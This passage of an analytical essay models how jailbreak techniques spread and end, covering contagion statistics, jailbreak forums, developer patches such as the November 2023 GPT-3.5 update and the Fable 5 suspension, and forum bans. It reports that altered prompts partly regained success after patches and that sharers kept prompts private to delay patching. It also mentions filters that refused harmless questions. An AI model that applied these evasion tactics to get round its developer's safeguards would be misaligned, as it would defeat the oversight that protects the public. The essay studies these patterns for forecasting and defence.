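The formula rearranges the levelling-off point, 1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>. *Estimation of the force of infection and infectious period of skin sores* gives the same relation for the share of people who have a disease at one time, once new infections and recoveries balance. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead used the share of agents that had ever mentioned a capability, which cannot fall. If 100 of 1,000 agents mentioned a capability on the first day and no agent mentioned it again, the formula would still give an *R*<sub>0</sub> of 1.11.

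The formula gives a value above 1 whenever any agent adopts. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge this and emphasize the differences between classes instead. But the size of those differences depends on which agents they count. Their main estimates include only the 18,350 agents that had mentioned at least one of the capabilities. When they included all 46,872 agents on the platform, the range shrank from 1.26–3.53 to 1.09–1.39.

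They also shuffled the posts' timestamps 1,000 times to test whether the references spread from agent to agent or arose independently. References to benign and dual-use capabilities were more clustered in time than chance would explain. The timing of references to risky ones was consistent with chance (p-value 0.993), so the value of 1.26 may not describe any spreading.

Their most striking claim is that the references would persist even if the platform greatly reduced transmission. They state that cutting transmission by a given percentage reduces *R*<sub>0</sub> by the same percentage. The table applies this rule to their most extreme case, a 70% cut combined with faster recovery, but leaves out the faster recovery. Including it should lower the values further.

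| Class | Original *R*<sub>0</sub> | 70% cut by the stated rule | Reported | Formula with *f* cut by 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 3.53 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Benign | 2.33 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Risky | 1.26 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

For risky content, the rule gives 1.26 × 0.3 = 0.38, well below 1, but Zerhoudi and colleagues report 1.03. They appear to have reduced *f* instead of *R*<sub>0</sub>. Multiplying *f* by 0.15 reproduces all three of their figures. Multiplying it by 0.7 also reproduces the 2.01 they give for dual-use capabilities after a 30% cut, where the rule gives 2.47. Since 1/(1 − *f*) is above 1 for any positive *f*, reducing *f* cannot bring *R*<sub>0</sub> below 1. By their own rule, a 70% cut would stop the spread of both risky and benign references.

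Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, studied 90,704 Moltbook agents over about three weeks and concluded that repeated exposure had diminishing returns. This would support the popularity view, but their figures conflict. If they measured exposure as a simple count, their fitted equation puts the chance of adopting at about 1% after one exposure, 3% after five and 9% after ten, so each exposure in this range adds more than the one before. In a separate analysis of 100 cascades, the adoption rate fell by 47% with each further exposure. They defined a cascade as any set of posts from two or more agents that shared a phrase of two to five words, so two agents could join the same cascade by using a common expression.

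Agents may also mention the same things without influencing one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook agents interacted constantly but barely adapted to one another. Similar instructions from their owners could explain many of the shared references. Moltbook therefore provides no usable value of *R*<sub>0</sub> for jailbreaks among people.

### Large cascades and large audiences

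Much better evidence on reach comes from people sharing ordinary content. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, traced about 1.2 billion postings of links to videos, pictures, news stories and petitions on Twitter in 2011 and 2012. When a user posted a link, the researchers checked whether any account the user followed had posted it earlier. If so, they credited the source the user named or, if the user named none, the most recent of those accounts. They used these credits to build a tree for each link, showing who had probably got it from whom.

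Most trees were tiny. Ten introductions of a link led to only three further postings on average, and about one tree in 4,000 reached 100 postings. Twitter doesn't seem to have been unusual in this respect, since *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) had found very similar patterns across seven online domains, including networked games.

Goel and colleagues then asked whether the larger trees had grown through one big broadcast or through many small steps. They defined structural virality as the average distance between two people in the tree:

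*ν* = (1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) Σ *d<sub>ij</sub>*

Here *n* is the number of people, *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of links between persons *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every ordered pair. If 100 people all copy a post from one account, most pairs are two links apart and *ν* is 1.98. If the same 101 people pass the post along in a single chain, *ν* is 34.

The largest picture and video cascades, with 10,000 postings or more, had a median structural virality below 3. They had mostly grown through broadcasts to large followings. Petitions depended more on people passing them along, and their median was between 7 and 8. Size had practically no correlation with structural virality for pictures and videos, and the correlation for news was only 0.2. Goel and colleagues concluded that if popularity is consistently related to anything, it is the size of the largest broadcast.

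Individual cascades varied widely, however. Among those with 100 to 1,000 postings, some were almost pure broadcasts and others had long, branching chains. Their growth curves weren't enough to tell them apart. In one sample, the cascade closest to a pure broadcast and the one with the longest chains had almost identical curves. Someone who tracked only the daily number of posts about a jailbreak would also struggle to tell how it was spreading.

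To explain these patterns, Goel and colleagues simulated simple contagion among 25 million users, repeating it a billion times for each combination of settings. The best match came when the average number of contacts multiplied by the chance of passing the link to each was about 0.5. On a network where everyone has a similar number of contacts, that would be too low for a large cascade. But when contacts are unequal, the critical value falls from 1 to

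1/(1 + (*σ*/*k*)²)

where *k* is the average number of contacts and *σ* is their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is three times the average, the critical value is 0.1. On a network as unequal as Twitter's it is close to zero, so a link that usually goes nowhere can occasionally reach an account with millions of followers. Goel and colleagues therefore call the popular notion of a tipping point "largely irrelevant" to the events they studied. Their simulation matched the number of large cascades and their average shape, but not the variety of shapes.

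These results are stronger evidence that reach matters than that one exposure is enough. Goel and colleagues credited each posting to a single source, so a user who had seen a link from six accounts looked the same as one who had seen it once. They also measured sharing, and reposting a video carries less risk than trying a jailbreak.

Under a different rule of behaviour, spread can again seem to have a tipping point. In the simulations of *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026), a behaviour spreads slowly until it reaches the well-connected core of the network, and then the number of new adopters jumps. The paper calls this jump a tipping point, but it examines runs that had already gone viral, so the jump may be only the start of rapid growth.

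### What the votes on JailbreakChat can reveal

For jailbreaks, a high position on a listing site may be the nearest equivalent of a large broadcast. JailbreakChat sorted its prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), so prompts that already had many votes were the easiest to find. Piet and colleagues collected 188 archived snapshots of the site from 26 February to 27 December 2023 and kept 76 general-purpose prompts.

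Suppose an older prompt has 300 votes and gains one a day, while a newer one has 100 and gains nine a day. Simulated novices, who choose in proportion to total votes, pick the older prompt 75% of the time, but simulated experienced users, who go by recent gains, pick it only 10% of the time. With equal numbers of novices and experienced users, the newer prompt gets 57.5% of the choices.

These rules are a reasonable guess at how people use a ranked list and aren't based on records of what visitors copied. The simulated users don't vote, so their choices never affect the rankings. The model takes each prompt's popularity from the archive and can't explain how the prompt became popular.

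On a real site, rankings and votes can reinforce each other. Suppose two equally good prompts start with one vote each, and every visitor picks one with probability proportional to its votes and then votes for it. In the long run, the first prompt's share of the votes is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Even someone who knew everything about the prompts and the visitors could not predict the winner before voting began. But after the first 100 votes, the share usually ends up within about ten percentage points of its current value. If jailbreak sites work like this, forecasts should be poor before a prompt appears but fairly good soon afterwards, even without measuring anybody's threshold.

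The early votes are therefore the most useful for forecasting, but Piet and colleagues discarded them. They defined each prompt's peak day as the day it received the most net votes, treated that as the day the prompt first appeared, and ignored everything before it. A rough date of popularity may be enough for testing jailbreak detectors, which was their purpose. But a forecaster needs the period they removed, when a prompt that was about to become popular might still have looked like the others.

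The original snapshots are still in the Internet Archive, so someone could reconstruct part of that period. There are several snapshots on some days and none on others. Piet and colleagues filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between snapshots, which would make a sudden jump in votes look like a steady climb. A reconstruction could place a take-off only somewhere between two snapshots, and it would still not show how many people saw each prompt and left without trying it.

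## The outside-events view: patches, releases and bans decide

A high ranking can spread a jailbreak only while the jailbreak works, and the developer can release a patch that stops it from working for nearly everyone at about the same time. No one has this power over riots or fashions. Police can arrest some rioters, but they can't make rioting impossible for everyone in the same hour. Platforms can also close the forums where people share jailbreaks, and the release of a new model can send every user looking for new techniques at once. On the outside-events view, such decisions explain most of a technique's rise and fall, and its users' thresholds explain little.

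### The race between growth and patching

In a forum of ten members with thresholds from 0 to 9, the first member tries a new technique on day 0 and one more joins each day, so all ten would be using it by day 9. If the developer patches the technique at the end of day 4, the spread stops at five users. A researcher who saw only the final number might conclude that the sixth member was unusually cautious, even though that member would have joined on day 5.

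The patch date matters more when growth is exponential. If *x*<sub>0</sub> people use a technique at first and their number doubles every *d* days, then after *T* days it has

*x*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup>

users. With a doubling time of five days, the number grows 64-fold in 30 days but only 8-fold in 15. Ten initial users would become 640 in the first case and 80 in the second. Only the ratio of *T* to *d* counts, though, so a developer that halves its patching time gains nothing if techniques also start to spread twice as fast.

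Luck with patch dates can produce very unequal outcomes. Suppose every technique is equally attractive and doubles its users every five days, and a patch is equally likely to arrive on any day, after an average wait of *m* = 15 days. The share of techniques still unpatched after *t* days is e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>. Growing *x*-fold takes *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*x*) days, so the share of techniques that grow at least *x*-fold is

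*x*<sup>−*d*/(*m* ln 2)</sup>

| Growth before the patch | Days needed | Share of techniques that get there |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 15 | 37% |
| 64-fold | 30 | 14% |
| 1,000-fold | 50 | 4% |

Half of the techniques would grow about fourfold or less. The largest cases would be limited in a real forum, because it would run out of members. But the example still produces many small successes and a few huge ones, much like the prompt families of 2023, without any thresholds, rankings or differences in quality.

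### The update of November 2023

Real patches can be as abrupt as the ones in these examples. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released during 2023. They used 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from smaller ones. The table gives the average share of forbidden questions that each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Large families | Smaller families |
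|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 69% | 64% |
| 13 June | 67% | 61% |
| 6 November | 10% | 16% |

On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from large families (71%) succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The model also refused simple sums when the researchers attached prompts that had stopped working, so they suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. Altering the prompts restored part of their earlier success rate, which suggests that a patch can stop a particular prompt from working without stopping the technique behind it.

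Whether the update stopped people from sharing jailbreaks is less clear. The last post from the oldest family, "Basic", came in October, almost four weeks before the November update, so that update can't have ended its spread, and the June version had barely reduced success. Among the 11 largest families, six had their last recorded post before 6 November and five were still getting posts afterwards. If the update had ended their spread, more of the last posts should have come in the weeks just after it. Only the "Advanced" family fits this pattern well, with a last post nine days after the update.

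This comparison could miss earlier changes to the ChatGPT website, because the researchers tested the model versions that OpenAI supplied to software developers. People can also keep posting prompts that no longer work, or that still work on other models, which weakens the comparison further.

Patches are an even weaker explanation for why the small families ended. These families lasted 42 days on average, and their prompts worked nearly as well as the famous ones in both March and June. If such a family appeared in April and had its last post in May, a patch probably didn't end it. Instead, too few people may have seen the prompts, thresholds may not have been met, or some posters may have lost interest.

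There is some evidence that sharers reacted to releases. The average length of jailbreak prompts peaked in June, September and November 2023, and Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced more capable versions of ChatGPT with better security in the same months. Users may have lengthened their prompts to get past the new safeguards. But OpenAI changed its products at other times too, so it is easy to find three matching months after the fact.

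### How quickly a developer can act

The recent patch with the best-documented dates concerns Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government ordered the company to deny access to foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

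A jailbreak had prompted the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* explains that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. The restored model came with an improved classifier, a small AI system that screens conversations, to block this behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic worked with the government on the new detection system.

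The suspension lasted 19 days. Use of a jailbreak that doubled every five days would have grown about 14-fold in that time if the model had stayed online, but nobody could use the model. Withdrawing a model is the fastest response a developer has, but it also cuts off every legitimate customer, so a forecaster should expect it only in unusual cases.

Two smaller changes to Fable 5 give a rough idea of how long a filter takes to adjust. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a harmless question about protein that triggered a switch to a weaker model just after the launch. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a more thorough revision. Staff spent several weeks rewriting a classifier's rules with advice from experts, then prepared new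 training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. Both changes loosened the filters. Tightening a filter might be quicker, because a developer in a hurry can accept more mistaken refusals for a while.

None of this gives the time from a technique's first use to its patch, which is the figure that matters most in the race. The 19 days are counted from the government's intervention, but Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak earlier. A developer might take longer to notice a technique that spreads on a private server than to patch it.

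Developers don't expect to stop jailbreaks permanently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak, but the company still suspected that no model can currently be made perfectly resistant.

### Keeping a technique quiet

A discoverer who announces a jailbreak publicly recruits users but also alerts the developer. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around its restrictions. By contrast, the Discord members who asked others to keep the "Anarchy" prompts off public platforms accepted slower growth in the hope that the prompts would take longer to be patched.

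Someone can also announce a jailbreak and withhold the method. Thousands of people might know that it exists, but none of them could adopt it, whatever their thresholds. The announcement could lead the developer to search for the weakness. If the developer found and fixed it in 15 days, a method released on day 20 would no longer work. If the developer had not found it by then, the method would reach a large audience that was already waiting, and use could jump on the first day without any build-up for a forecaster to notice.

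A dataset of posted jailbreaks therefore leaves out some of the most closely guarded techniques. Their failure to spread doesn't show that users had high thresholds or little interest.

### When a platform closes the forum

Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, when it had more than 229,000 users according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. It had about 13,500 members in 2023, so its membership grew about 17-fold in two years while developers kept patching, although the count includes people who no longer visit. Patches may have ended many techniques without reducing demand for new ones.

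Reddit's notice cited a violation of Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb describes as a rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit. PiunikaWeb also mentions speculation that the company was protecting its data deals with AI developers. The RoboRhythms blog post *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* interprets the ban as a product decision rather than a response to an outside legal demand. Members reportedly had no warning. Within hours of the closure, PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling Discord servers and moving prompts to decentralized platforms, but it gave no numbers.

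Older Reddit bans suggest that much of the activity would not have survived the move. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. One supported Donald Trump and the other was for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. In the 120 days after the move, compared with the 120 days before, daily posts fell by an estimated 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel one, and fewer newcomers joined.

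The average number of posts per user rose after the move, mostly because the most active users were the ones who moved. The Trump supporters whose usernames the researchers could match across the two sites had averaged 127 posts on Reddit in the earlier period, compared with 37 for the whole community. Even these users became less active after moving.

A loss of that size could decide whether a technique spreads. Suppose each jailbreak user passes a technique to two others before giving it up, and that this number falls in proportion to posting. The number would drop to 0.9 with the first community's losses and to 0.54 with the second's. Both are below one, so use would shrink. But a technique that starts at four would drop only to 1.8 or 1.08 and could keep growing. A ban might therefore stop mediocre techniques but only slow the spread of the best ones.

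How many people move after a ban depends on how attached they are to the community. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) compared two banned subreddits, some of whose members had joined Voat, a largely unmoderated copy of Reddit: FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people, and GreatAwakening, which promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. They estimated that 4% of FatPeopleHate's users left Reddit and joined Voat, compared with 20% of GreatAwakening's. About 65% of FatPeopleHate's users stayed on Reddit and never joined Voat, compared with 30% of GreatAwakening's.

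These estimates are approximate because they rely on matching usernames and counting surges in new Voat accounts. The gap between the communities remained when the researchers changed the definition of a participant. A few very active users drove much of GreatAwakening's growth on Voat.

Most people who shared jailbreaks in 2023 did so only once, so they seem more like the casual users of FatPeopleHate, while the few who refined prompts for months may be more like the committed QAnon users. If so, closing a jailbreak forum would remove much of the audience, but most of the people who develop techniques would stay in touch elsewhere.

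A ban also breaks up the relationships that complex contagion relies on. Monti and colleagues linked users who had commented on the same post, and found that only about 17% of GreatAwakening's network reappeared on Voat. Someone who would try a jailbreak only after hearing about it from two trusted people may lose contact with one or both when the community moves.

There is little sign that some users' departure makes everyone else leave. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) studied what happened when Reddit's new terms forced several popular apps for reading the site to close. People who had relied on those apps became much less active, but this did not set off a cascade of departures among other users. *Reddit Rehab* also notes that after bans of hateful subreddits, most members stay active in other subreddits. Former members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak could likewise move to other places on Reddit, such as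 general AI forums.

Counting posts at a migration's destination can overstate its size. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted activity in related Voat communities during the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. Activity rose from 180 posts and comments to 46,750 for FatPeopleHate, and from 3,727 to 36,051 for GreatAwakening. These large increases start from low counts and don't show how much activity Reddit lost.

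People's statements about moving also don't give a reliable count. In the FatPeopleHate case, the share of Voat activity that explicitly discussed migration fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, although the number of such messages must have risen from about seven to about 260. Ahmed's strict keyword search found only 13% of the real migration messages, and about four-fifths of its matches were wrong. Reports that Discord servers were "filling up" after the 2025 ban could reflect either a large migration or a small, noisy one.

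### Are patches really outside events?

Defenders of the threshold and popularity views can reasonably reply that developers may patch a jailbreak because it has become popular. The spread would then cause the patch that ends it, so a model of the spread should include the patch.

Suppose, as a simple example, that a jailbreak starts with ten users, the developer notices it when it reaches 1,000, and a patch takes another 15 days.

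| Doubling time | Day of the patch | Users at the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 32 | 64,000 |
| 5 days | 48 | 8,000 |
| 10 days | 81 | 2,800 |

The techniques that are patched earliest have the most users, because fast growth leads to both early patches and high user numbers. A researcher who treated the patch dates as outside events might wrongly conclude that quick patching helps jailbreaks spread. The initial number of users affects the date of the patch but not the final number of users. The developer's rule acts like the upper thresholds in Granovetter and Soong's model, except that one organisation's threshold applies to everybody.

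The Discord members who hid the "Anarchy" prompts evidently believed that developers work this way, but the November 2023 results only partly support the idea. If OpenAI had been responding mainly to popularity, prompts from obscure families should have been largely unaffected. Instead, their average success fell by about 74% from the June version, compared with 85% for the large families. The best obscure prompt still worked 87% of the time, while the best one from a large family worked 48% of the time. Obscure prompts may have become less effective because many of them resembled the famous ones.

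Fable 5 is a clearer exception. Anthropic patched that jailbreak because Amazon's researchers had found it and the government had objected. Neither Anthropic nor the Center for AI Safety describes it as spreading among users. Anthropic considered it narrow and said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

Developers may be moving further in this direction. Anthropic has called for a shared industry framework for judging how severe a jailbreak is. According to the Center for AI Safety, it has also reportedly agreed with the US government to look for security risks proactively. If developers patch the most dangerous techniques first, a harmless but popular one could survive for months while a dangerous one disappears before ten people have used it. Popularity would then predict patches mainly for the techniques that developers care least about.

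### Forecasting the patch

A forecaster who takes this view needs two estimates that the other views leave out. The first is the chance that the developer will patch a technique on a given day, and how that chance changes with the technique's popularity and severity. The second is the share of users who can carry on afterwards with an altered version. The forecaster can also account for model releases and changes to platform rules that companies announce in advance. X, for example, published new terms against jailbreaking before they were due to take effect on 15 January 2026.

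Even good estimates would leave a wide range of predictions. If the number of users doubles every five days, a ten-day error in the expected patch date changes the predicted number by a factor of four. Someone inside the company would have a large advantage over an outsider because they would know which fixes were in progress.

Open-weight models can test this view. Users can download these models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't patch them. If patches decide how long a technique lasts, jailbreaks for such models should stay in use much longer than jailbreaks for ChatGPT or Claude. If they fall out of use just as quickly, something other than patches must be ending them.

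A developer would struggle to check its own forecasts, because it would patch the techniques it expected to spread and never learn whether they would have spread without the patch. To find out, it would have to leave some low-risk techniques unpatched and count how many people adopted them.

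## Do users need to see a jailbreak work more than once?

Until a developer patches a jailbreak, its spread depends on how people react to reports that it works. On the popularity view, the first report is as persuasive as any later one. On the threshold view, many people ignore the first report and try the jailbreak after the second or third.

The exposure curve measures this difference. Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg (2011), in *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, calculate it as

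*p*(*k*) = *I*(*k*)/*E*(*k*)

Here *E*(*k*) is the number of people who at some point had seen exactly *k* others adopt something and hadn't adopted it themselves. *I*(*k*) is the number of them who then adopted it before seeing another adopter. If 1,000 forum members see one report of a jailbreak and 20 of them try it before seeing a second, *p*(1) is 2%.

The table compares three invented forums. In forum A, 10% of the members who haven't yet tried the technique try it after each sighting. In forum B, half of the members have a 20% chance of trying it after each sighting, and the other half will never try it. In forum C, 10% of members need one sighting before they try it, 30% need two, 15% need three, and the rest need more or will never try it.

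| Sighting | Forum A | Forum B | Forum C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 9% | 33% |
| Third | 10% | 8% | 25% |

The curve falls in forum B because the willing members adopt first, so a growing share of those who remain were never interested. Since real people differ in interest, the popularity view predicts a gently falling curve. A clear rise from the first sighting to the second would favour the threshold view, provided people who see two reports are otherwise like those who see one.

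### An experiment with health buddies

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) recruited 1,528 participants from health websites and randomly assigned each a set of anonymous "health buddies" whom they couldn't contact. Whenever a buddy joined a health forum open only to participants, the participant received an email invitation to join too. Centola therefore knew how many invitations each person had received before joining.

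Each of the six trials compared two networks of the same size, with 98, 128 or 144 people in each. A person's buddies were often buddies with one another in the clustered network, but rarely in the random one. Everyone in a trial had the same number of buddies, either six or eight. The spread started with invitations from one randomly chosen person, and Centola followed it for three weeks.

On average, 54% of people joined the forum in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. The clustered networks gained about one member an hour, while the random ones gained one every four hours and 20 minutes. If one invitation had been as effective as several, the random networks should have done at least as well, because fewer of their invitations went to people who had already received one. Participants were also significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after the first.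 A third had a smaller effect, and Centola detected no effect from further invitations, perhaps because few people received that many.

This is good evidence that reinforcement can matter, but many people adopted without it. Even studies cited as evidence for complex contagion find a substantial chance of adoption after one contact has adopted, as Shamsaddini and Rahimian (2025) point out in *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy*.

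The experiment also can't separate the effect of a second person from that of a second email, which may have reminded people about the forum. And the forum became more useful as people joined, because members wrote most of its content, whereas a jailbreak prompt works equally well however many people use it, at least until it is patched.

Reinforcement may matter more for continued use. Fewer than 15% of the people who joined the forum after one invitation came back, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. Centola attributes this to social reinforcement. But people with several invitations probably joined later on average, when the forum had more to read.

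### Is a jailbreak more like politics or a joke?

Romero and colleagues did a less controlled but much larger study of how hashtags spread on Twitter. They collected over three billion messages from more than 60 million users between August 2009 and January 2010. For each of the 500 hashtags with the most users, they plotted the chance of adoption against the number of exposures. They counted people as exposed when somebody they had mentioned in at least three tweets used the hashtag. On average, the chance of adoption peaked at only about 2%, between the second and fourth exposures, and then declined.

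They described each curve with two numbers. Stickiness is the curve's highest point. Persistence is the area under the curve divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses it. A hashtag has high persistence if later exposures remain almost as effective as the best one.

Political hashtags were unusually persistent. Conversational ones such as #cantlivewithout were sticky but not persistent, so people who didn't adopt them after a few exposures probably never would. Romero and colleagues suggest that political hashtags are riskier to use because they can alienate a user's friends. That is a plausible reason for their persistence, but sports hashtags were also persistent, and supporting a cricket team online seems to carry little social risk.

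*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) summarizes such research as showing that political hashtags need reinforcement, while ordinary content often spreads after one exposure. The 2011 data show a weaker contrast, because the average hashtag also did best after two to four exposures.

Using a hashtag is a public act, so it is closer to sharing a jailbreak than to using one privately, which has no audience to offend. Someone who posts a jailbreak under a recognisable name may worry about the developer's reaction, much as someone who posts a political hashtag may worry about their friends' reactions. A short prompt that people try for amusement seems more like #cantlivewithout than a political slogan. Jailbreaks might also be compared to technology hashtags, which had below-average stickiness and unremarkable persistence.

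All 500 hashtags had already succeeded, so their curves can't explain why most hashtags, or most jailbreaks, fail. Romero and colleagues also describe the curves as a tool for prediction that doesn't necessarily measure influence.

### Friends who would have adopted anyway

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, list several reasons why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey may have inspired him. They may have become friends because they both love thrills. Or the bridge may be collapsing, making jumping the safest choice for both.

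When two friends on a Discord server start using the same jailbreak a day apart, one may have copied the other. They may also have met because both enjoy getting around restrictions, an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or both may have switched because a patch broke the technique they used before. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes homophily and shared surroundings as nearly ubiquitous problems in this kind of research. The explanation matters because deleting the first friend's post would prevent the second friend's use only if the second was copying.

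Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, estimated how much of the shared adoption among friends can be explained by their similarity. They tracked the adoption of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007, in a network of 27.4 million instant-messaging users. The share of contacts who used the service was five times as high for adopters as for non-adopters. Friends also adopted within two days of each other more often than shuffled adoption dates would predict. Zerhoudi and colleagues' timing test on Moltbook also relied on shuffled dates, and similarity alone can produce a positive result on such a test.

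Aral and colleagues then compared people who had adopting friends with people who had none but were about equally likely to have them, based on 46 characteristics, including location, phone use and the kinds of web pages they viewed. In an early comparison, people with at least one adopting friend were nine times as likely to adopt as people chosen at random, but only about three times as likely as their matches. Similarity explained just over half of the adoption among people with adopting friends. Ignoring similarity exaggerated influence most soon after the launch, when a forecaster would most want to measure it.

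Matching also changed the shape of the exposure curve. When people with adopting friends were compared with people chosen at random, each extra adopting friend seemed to have a larger effect than the one before, as in complex contagion. Each extra friend had about the same effect or a smaller one when the comparison was with the matched group. People with many adopting friends were especially similar to those friends, and the random comparison had made that similarity look like reinforcement.

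The remaining influence is an upper limit, because people can also be alike in ways the researchers didn't record. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their earlier adoptions. Matching on these preferences reduced the estimated influence by more than matching on the earlier adoptions themselves or on other recorded characteristics. An equivalent study of jailbreaks would compare people who had previously tried similar techniques.

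### Why more records don't solve the problem

Shalizi and Thomas showed that better matching can't generally remove the problem. Suppose that a taste for breaking rules affects both who becomes friends and who uses jailbreaks, and that nobody has recorded it. The chain of causes is then

Joey's use yesterday ← Joey's taste → friendship ← Ian's taste → Ian's use today

Joey's use of a jailbreak suggests that he likes breaking rules. Because friends tend to be alike, it also suggests that his friend Ian does, which would make Ian more likely to use a jailbreak today. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if neither influences the other.

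This chain remains even if a researcher adds Ian's own history or a third friend to the data, or assumes that all the relationships are linear. To measure contagion without an experiment, the researcher would have to record the traits that affect the behaviour or the traits that affect friendship. Shalizi and Thomas criticise Aral and colleagues on this point, because the 46 characteristics in that study may have left out something important. Centola's experiment avoids the problem because participants didn't choose their buddies.

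Combining data from different communities can also make reinforcement appear where there is none. Suppose each sighting of a jailbreak persuades 1% of people on a general forum and 4% on a hobbyists' server to try it, regardless of what they have seen before. Of 1,000 people who have seen it once, 900 are on the general forum and 100 are hobbyists, so 13 try it, or 1.3%. Of 100 people who have seen it five times, 20 are on the general forum and 80 are hobbyists, so about 3.4% try it. The combined rate more than doubles, although earlier sightings have no effect in either community.

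Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026) show in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* that this effect can even look like a threshold. In one of their models, each additional adopter within every group has less influence than the last, yet the combined data show a sudden jump in adoption at about nine adopters. The researchers recommend experiments or, failing that, controls for known differences between groups.

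Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical remedy in *Emergent contagion complexity*. They simulated two largely separate communities with the same 1% and 4% chances, and a single curve fitted to everyone had the S-shape that researchers often associate with complex contagion. They then withheld some people's adoption records and tested whether one curve or several better predicted the missing records. The test correctly chose two curves for these data, and one curve when everybody followed the same complex rule. The test requires a complete map of who is connected to whom, and Tang and colleagues have not yet found a real case of the effect.

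### What adoption times can reveal

Other researchers have tried to tell the two kinds of contagion apart by the order and timing of adoptions. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues, 2023) uses the relationship between when people adopt and how many contacts they have. Well-connected people tend to adopt early in a simple contagion, but late if everyone waits for a certain share of their contacts to adopt first.

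Shamsaddini and Rahimian improved on this by measuring how long adoption takes to travel around loops in the network. Complex contagion depends on groups of mutual acquaintances, which form short loops. In simulations on three real networks, their method usually identified the right kind of contagion and could estimate thresholds of two to five adopters exactly. It worked poorly when the threshold was seven or more, because people rarely had that many adopting contacts and most adopters had adopted by chance before reaching it.

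Both methods assume that everyone follows the same rule. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (Andres, Ódor and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies each person separately, using only the adoption times of that person and their contacts. Each adoption is classed as simple contagion, complex contagion or spontaneous adoption, which includes responses to news or advertising. In simulations, the best method was right 87% of the time when settings such as each person's threshold were known, and about 70% of the time when they were not. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

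They then applied two methods to 6,274 people who had tweeted hashtags about France's yellow vest protests. One was a likelihood method, which finds the rule that makes the observed times most probable. The other was a random forest, a machine-learning classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Type of adoption | Likelihood method | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 71% | 15% |
| Complex | 23% | 6% |
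| Spontaneous | 6% | 79% |

Andres and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to the delay between being persuaded and posting. When they retrained the random forest on simulations that included such delays, it classified most adoptions as simple. That is surprising for a contentious political hashtag, but the result can't be checked because nobody knows the true answer.

Delays would cause a similar problem with jailbreaks. Someone might see a report of a prompt on Monday and decide to try it, then see two more reports before using it on Friday. The data would show three sightings before adoption, even though one had been enough.

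Early data can mislead in the opposite direction. *Competition between simple and complex contagion on temporal networks* (2024) notes that when a population contains both kinds of adopter, those who need only one exposure adopt first and then trigger adoption by the others. A forecaster with a few days of data would mostly see these early adopters and might wrongly conclude that nobody needs reinforcement.

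### Which uses of jailbreaks might need reinforcement

None of these studies involved jailbreaks, so what follows is inference.

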